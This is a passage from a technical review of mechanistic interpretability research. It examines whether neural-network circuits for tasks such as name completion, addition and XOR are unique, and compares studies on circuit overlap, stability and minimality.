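The results on templates and on word frequency do not contradict each other, because the researchers changed different things about the inputs and measured different things about the circuits:

| What differs between the inputs | Overlap between circuits | Transfer of function |
|---|---|---|
| Template | low or almost none between groups | no systematic test |
| Word frequency | about the same as between repeated searches | high on average |
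| Rule the model has to follow | low | little or none |

Changing the order of names could easily require a different computation, since a rule like "pick the second name" works in only one order. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the copying rule the same. For subject–verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between circuits for different groups of templates, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and found overlaps between 0.54 and 0.84. The two studies used different models and search methods, and both combined many prompts in each circuit, so the template may not account for the whole difference.

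Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits found on one template work on prompts from another, and Wu and colleagues report only a single failed intervention. A good test would extract several circuits for each template, run every circuit on every template, and compare transfer between templates with transfer between circuits from repeated searches on the same template. If the circuits transfer well between templates, much of the variation that both groups found could come from the network having several routes that do the same job. If they don't, the network needs different parts for different templates.

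Bayat Makou and colleagues partly tested this by removing the unrelated words from the middle of the copying prompts. In Pythia-160M, the circuit found on the usual prompts got 89% right on the shortened ones, compared with 83% for the circuit found on the shortened prompts themselves. The shortened prompts' circuit got 80% right on the usual prompts, compared with 92% for the usual prompts' own circuit. Both kinds of prompt follow the same rule, so the experiment doesn't settle what would happen if the order of names changed.

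A transfer test on edges could still miss the differences in signals that Franco and colleagues describe, because keeping an edge lets any signal pass. If two templates use the same edges to carry different information, their circuits will transfer perfectly even though the computations differ.

### When circuit families match differences in accuracy

Another way to test whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms is to see whether the model also performs differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) does this for addition in Gemma-2 2B. It divides the problems by how many digits each number has, from one to eight, which gives 64 subtasks.

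Sun gave each edge a score for how much removing it alone changes the model's performance, without choosing which edges to keep. He calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two subtasks, he ranked the edges by score for each and computed the correlation K between the two rankings. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if K is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average K between subtasks is above ε for every division of the task the researcher considers.

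With a threshold of α = 0.6, the 64 subtasks formed about five families: problems where both numbers have the same number of digits, where their lengths differ by one digit, where the first number is longer, where the second is longer, and where the second has a single digit. At α = 0.4 all the subtasks belong to one family, while near α = 1 each forms its own family. Most of the splits happen between 0.58 and 0.79, so the number of families depends heavily on the threshold.

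Two members of a family can also have a similarity below the threshold, because subtasks belong to the same family whenever a chain of α-equivalent subtasks connects them. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.28.

The families match differences in performance. Addition gives the same result in either order, but the model was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Within a family, accuracy changed smoothly. In the copying task, by contrast, the four larger Pythia models were about equally accurate in every frequency band. The addition results suggest that the differences between those circuits are real, but Sun's comparison is a correlation. Harder problems might lower the accuracy and change the edge scores even if the model used the same method for all of them.

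### Consistency and specificity

How much two circuits overlap also depends on the size of their parts. Li and Subramani compared circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits of single neurons, using six tasks and five models with roughly two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts as the circuit. The task circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

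A method is consistent if most of an individual circuit also belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they removed a task's own circuit and then the other tasks' circuits, and compared how much each removal lowered the task's accuracy. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| Parts | Consistency: median share of an individual circuit in the task circuit | Specificity: extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
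|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are almost the same for every example, but they are also similar across tasks. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to a task, but they vary greatly between examples. Another attribution method, RelP, showed the same contrast. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits of learned features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

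Large MLP blocks account for much of the consistency. If a whole block counts as one part, the circuits for two examples can share that part even when they use entirely different neurons within it. In one of the Llama models, 17 parts belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. One of the other three was an attention head that attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker.

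There were exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for name completion didn't lower accuracy on that task, so the neurons that recur most often aren't always necessary. For addition, even some heads and blocks were fairly specific to the task. Li and Subramani removed only those in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, which eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

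The search method can affect overlap more than the task does. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average at the level of heads and blocks, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A low overlap between two templates is therefore informative only when the same method, with parts of the same size, finds a much higher overlap between prompts in the same template. The two template groups that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small meet this condition, but most of the neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found would not.

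## Whether there is one minimal circuit

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one. This would be justified for input features, because Bassan and colleagues prove that a function of binary inputs has exactly one subset-minimal set of features that determines its output on every input.

If two sets of features, S and T, are each sufficient, so is their overlap. Suppose any two inputs x and y have the same values on the overlap, and let z be the input that copies x on S and y everywhere else. Since z matches x on S, f(z) = f(x). It also matches y on all of T, because x and y agree where S and T overlap, so f(z) = f(y). Therefore f(x) = f(y), which means the overlap determines the output. Two different subset-minimal sufficient sets can't exist, because their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set inside at least one of them.

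Only one minimal set of features determines a function's output on every input, so a greedy search finds the same set whatever order it tests the features in. For a single input, there can be many minimal sets. Suppose a function outputs 1 when at least five of its ten inputs are 1. If all ten are 1, any five of them are enough to determine the output, so there are 252 minimal sets. The only minimal set that works for every input contains all ten features.

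A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit. In the earlier XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal for all four inputs. They share no nodes, so their overlap is the empty circuit, which does not agree with the network on every input. Replacing v₂ with v₃, v₄ with v₅, or both gives three more subset-minimal circuits.

The proof doesn't apply to circuits because "sufficient" is a weaker condition for them. A sufficient set of features determines the output whatever values the other features have. By contrast, the circuit {v₁} gives the right output when the other nodes are 0, but not when v₂ is 1 and the rest are 0. Mixing values from two inputs can therefore change the output.

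### Counting every circuit in a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. The search found 85 circuits that compute XOR without error. Some of these may contain others, so there could be fewer minimal circuits. But choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in the paper's experiments.

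They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, with more than 45,000 in total. One reason is that a neuron can have more than two values. If it computes x₁ + x₂, its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do.

Another reason is that some combinations of values never occur. If neurons A and B are never both 0, a later neuron may fit "not A" and "B and not A" equally well. These two readings agree on every combination that does occur, so the total overstates the number of real alternatives.

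The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

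### Circuits with few shared edges in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask over the model's edges to find one circuit, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. For name completion, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model. Under zero ablation, both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them.

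Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, about half the actual overlap. The penalty was designed to keep the overlap low. Without it, the overlap between two searches with different random seeds was 18.5%.

In 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, each circuit contains only about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 unrelated circuits would be extremely unlikely to share even one edge. An 11-edge intersection of their circuits also gave the right answer on more than 90% of prompts by itself.

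They extracted a circuit of three edges from these 11, and it is right 86.7% of the time. It leads from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to, which suggests how such a small circuit could work. No edge in the circuit controls where the head attends, so it probably attends to all the words about equally. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once, which favors the other name. If so, the circuit picks the name that occurs less often, which may not be what the full model does.

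Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while deleting any two reduces it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though they did find small circuits that work for one order of names. So for the whole task, the three edges look more like a common core than their conclusion suggests.

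The amount of overlap also depends on what counts as agreement. Accuracy in this task compares only the scores of two names. Among circuits found with another method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when the search had to match the model's predictions for all possible next words.

### A theorem about circuits with little overlap

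Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that such pairs of circuits exist. They assume that each edge adds a fixed contribution to the output scores on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. With N prompts and m scores per prompt, this effect is a point in a space with D = Nm dimensions. They divide the space into cells of width δ. If no contribution is larger than B, the circuits with s edges fall into at most about

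(2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must be in the same cell, and their scores differ by at most δ. If one cell contains enough circuits, two of them must also have a low overlap.

This argument shows that two circuits match each other, but not that either matches the network, since both could give the same wrong answers. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every pruned circuit's scores are close enough to the network's to preserve the network's answers. But this assumption alone makes every pruned circuit faithful, so there is no need to count cells.

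The counting condition is also hard to meet. The theorem treats GPT-2 small as having 156 edges, one for each attention head and MLP block, which gives fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. If the range of each score is divided into 100 cells, 23 scores give 10⁴⁶ cells. The argument therefore works for at most 11 prompts, even if each prompt contributes only the scores of the two names. The measured overlaps are much better evidence that different circuits can do the same task.

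### Separate groups of neurons that change an answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models with roughly one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last position with those from a simpler question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba). The replacement often made the model rank the simpler question's answer above the right one.

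Replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In those 28 cases, the smallest subset whose replacement changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of them, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common changed the answer.

Separate subsets could change the answer more often when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by how far the right answer's raw score exceeded the alternative's. Separate subsets could change the answer in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and so calls this result exploratory.

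Part of the connection is arithmetic. If each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5, it takes five to reverse a lead of 2, so the 12 can contain two separate groups of five. It takes nine to reverse a lead of 4, and any two groups of nine must overlap. These groups change the answer, but they are not necessarily circuits sufficient to produce the original one.

### Circuits that depend on the analyst's choices

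Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the measure of agreement. A circuit was found with 7,561 of the combinations, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement lists the layers that matter most and whether the circuit involves few or many components. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, which covered 41% of the circuits, attributes the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, which covered 28%, attributes it to late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of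 pairs still differed.

The circuits are not interchangeable either. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but unrelated errors would produce almost as much agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

However, many of these circuits don't do the task. A third have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, barely above chance. The results are strong evidence that an analyst's settings matter, but they don't show that GPT-2 contains thousands of sufficient circuits.

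### Whether several circuits undermine the explanation

The argument against circuit explanations has four premises:

1. A circuit explanation claims to show how the network produces a behaviour.
2. The only evidence for it is that the circuit is small and agrees with the network.
3. Several different circuits are equally small and agree equally well.
4. At most one of them can be how the network produces the behaviour.

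If all four are true, the evidence gives no reason to believe one explanation over another.

The third premise is true of some small networks. It is plausible for language models, but nobody has proved that the circuits found in them are minimal, and many of those circuits passed only a weak test of agreement.

The fourth premise is the weakest. In the earlier network where two neurons copy the same input, either neuron is a sufficient circuit, and the network uses both. In the XOR network, there may be no fact about which circuit is the real one. We can correctly say that v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, leaving v₁ to supply the output, or that v₁, v₂ and v₄ cancel one another, leaving v₃ and v₅ to supply it.

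The second premise is false, because researchers can also test what happens to the full network without the circuit. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first of their two name circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Deleting the second circuit had the same effect. Their search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. These results are evidence that both circuits matter, but they don't favor either one.

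The argument therefore refutes the claim that a circuit is the only mechanism, but not the claim that it is sufficient. This matters to an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling one sufficient circuit may leave another working.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses the more pragmatic response of judging explanations by how well they help people predict and control the network. It compares the situation to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

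### Reporting the core or the whole family

One way to deal with competing circuits is to report only the parts they all share. For input features, this gives the unique minimal set, but in the XOR network the circuits have no parts in common. The result also depends on which circuits the search found, because finding another circuit can remove parts from the shared set but cannot add any.

Under a monotone test, a part belongs to every passing circuit exactly when removing it alone makes the full network fail. None of Chen and colleagues' three edges would meet this condition, because the full model still works almost perfectly when any one of them is removed. But the circuit left after that removal has more than 32,000 edges, and an edge can be absent from large passing circuits like this one and still belong to all the small ones.

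A common core can also be an artefact of the software. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from an ordinary and a weight-sparse transformer, both trained to predict the next step in a formal proof. The two models' sets of top-ranked attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

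Another possibility is to report every minimal circuit, sometimes with a short description instead of a list. For example, if a network has 20 pairs of identical neurons and needs one from each pair, "one from each pair" describes all of its minimal circuits, of which there are about a million. Finding such a description in a trained network is much harder, since even counting the small circuits for one input is #P-complete.

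Mahale proposes reporting how often the most common statement appears across all reasonable settings, and accepting the statement only if it appears in a large enough share of them, for example 80%. This would expose explanations that depend on one analyst's choices, but it wouldn't show that the statement is true, because all the methods could share the same bias.

Choosing the circuit with the best faithfulness score is not very reliable, so a small difference in score is a weak reason to prefer one circuit over another. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answer less often on new prompts. On one of the four tasks, they counted correct answers instead of matches with the model.

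### Whether agreement on every input leaves only one circuit

Requiring agreement on more inputs rules out circuits that match the network by chance, but it can increase the number of minimal circuits. On the input (0, 0), the XOR network and the empty circuit both output 0, so the empty circuit is the only subset-minimal circuit for that input. Five circuits are subset-minimal for all four inputs together, and there are no other inputs to test that could rule any of them out.

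In this network, {v₁} is the only smallest circuit, but other networks can have several of the same size. Suppose three neurons all copy a binary input x, and the output is step(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1.5), a majority vote. Under zero ablation, any two neurons give the correct output for both inputs, but one neuron does not. This network therefore has three minimum circuits, and no neuron belongs to all of them. Each circuit also gives the correct output under a stricter ablation, where the missing neuron can be either 0 or 1 regardless of the input, because the other two form a majority. The minimum circuit is therefore not unique here, even if it must match the full network on every input under the stricter ablation.

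A stricter test of the output sometimes leaves only one minimal circuit. Sussmann studied tanh networks with one hidden layer and gave four conditions under which they can be compressed. If none of these conditions holds, no set of hidden neurons makes contributions that cancel on every input, so zero-ablating any set changes the output on some input. Only the whole network then matches the output on every input. Almost all networks of this kind are incompressible, so requiring exact agreement on every input usually leaves the whole network as the only circuit.
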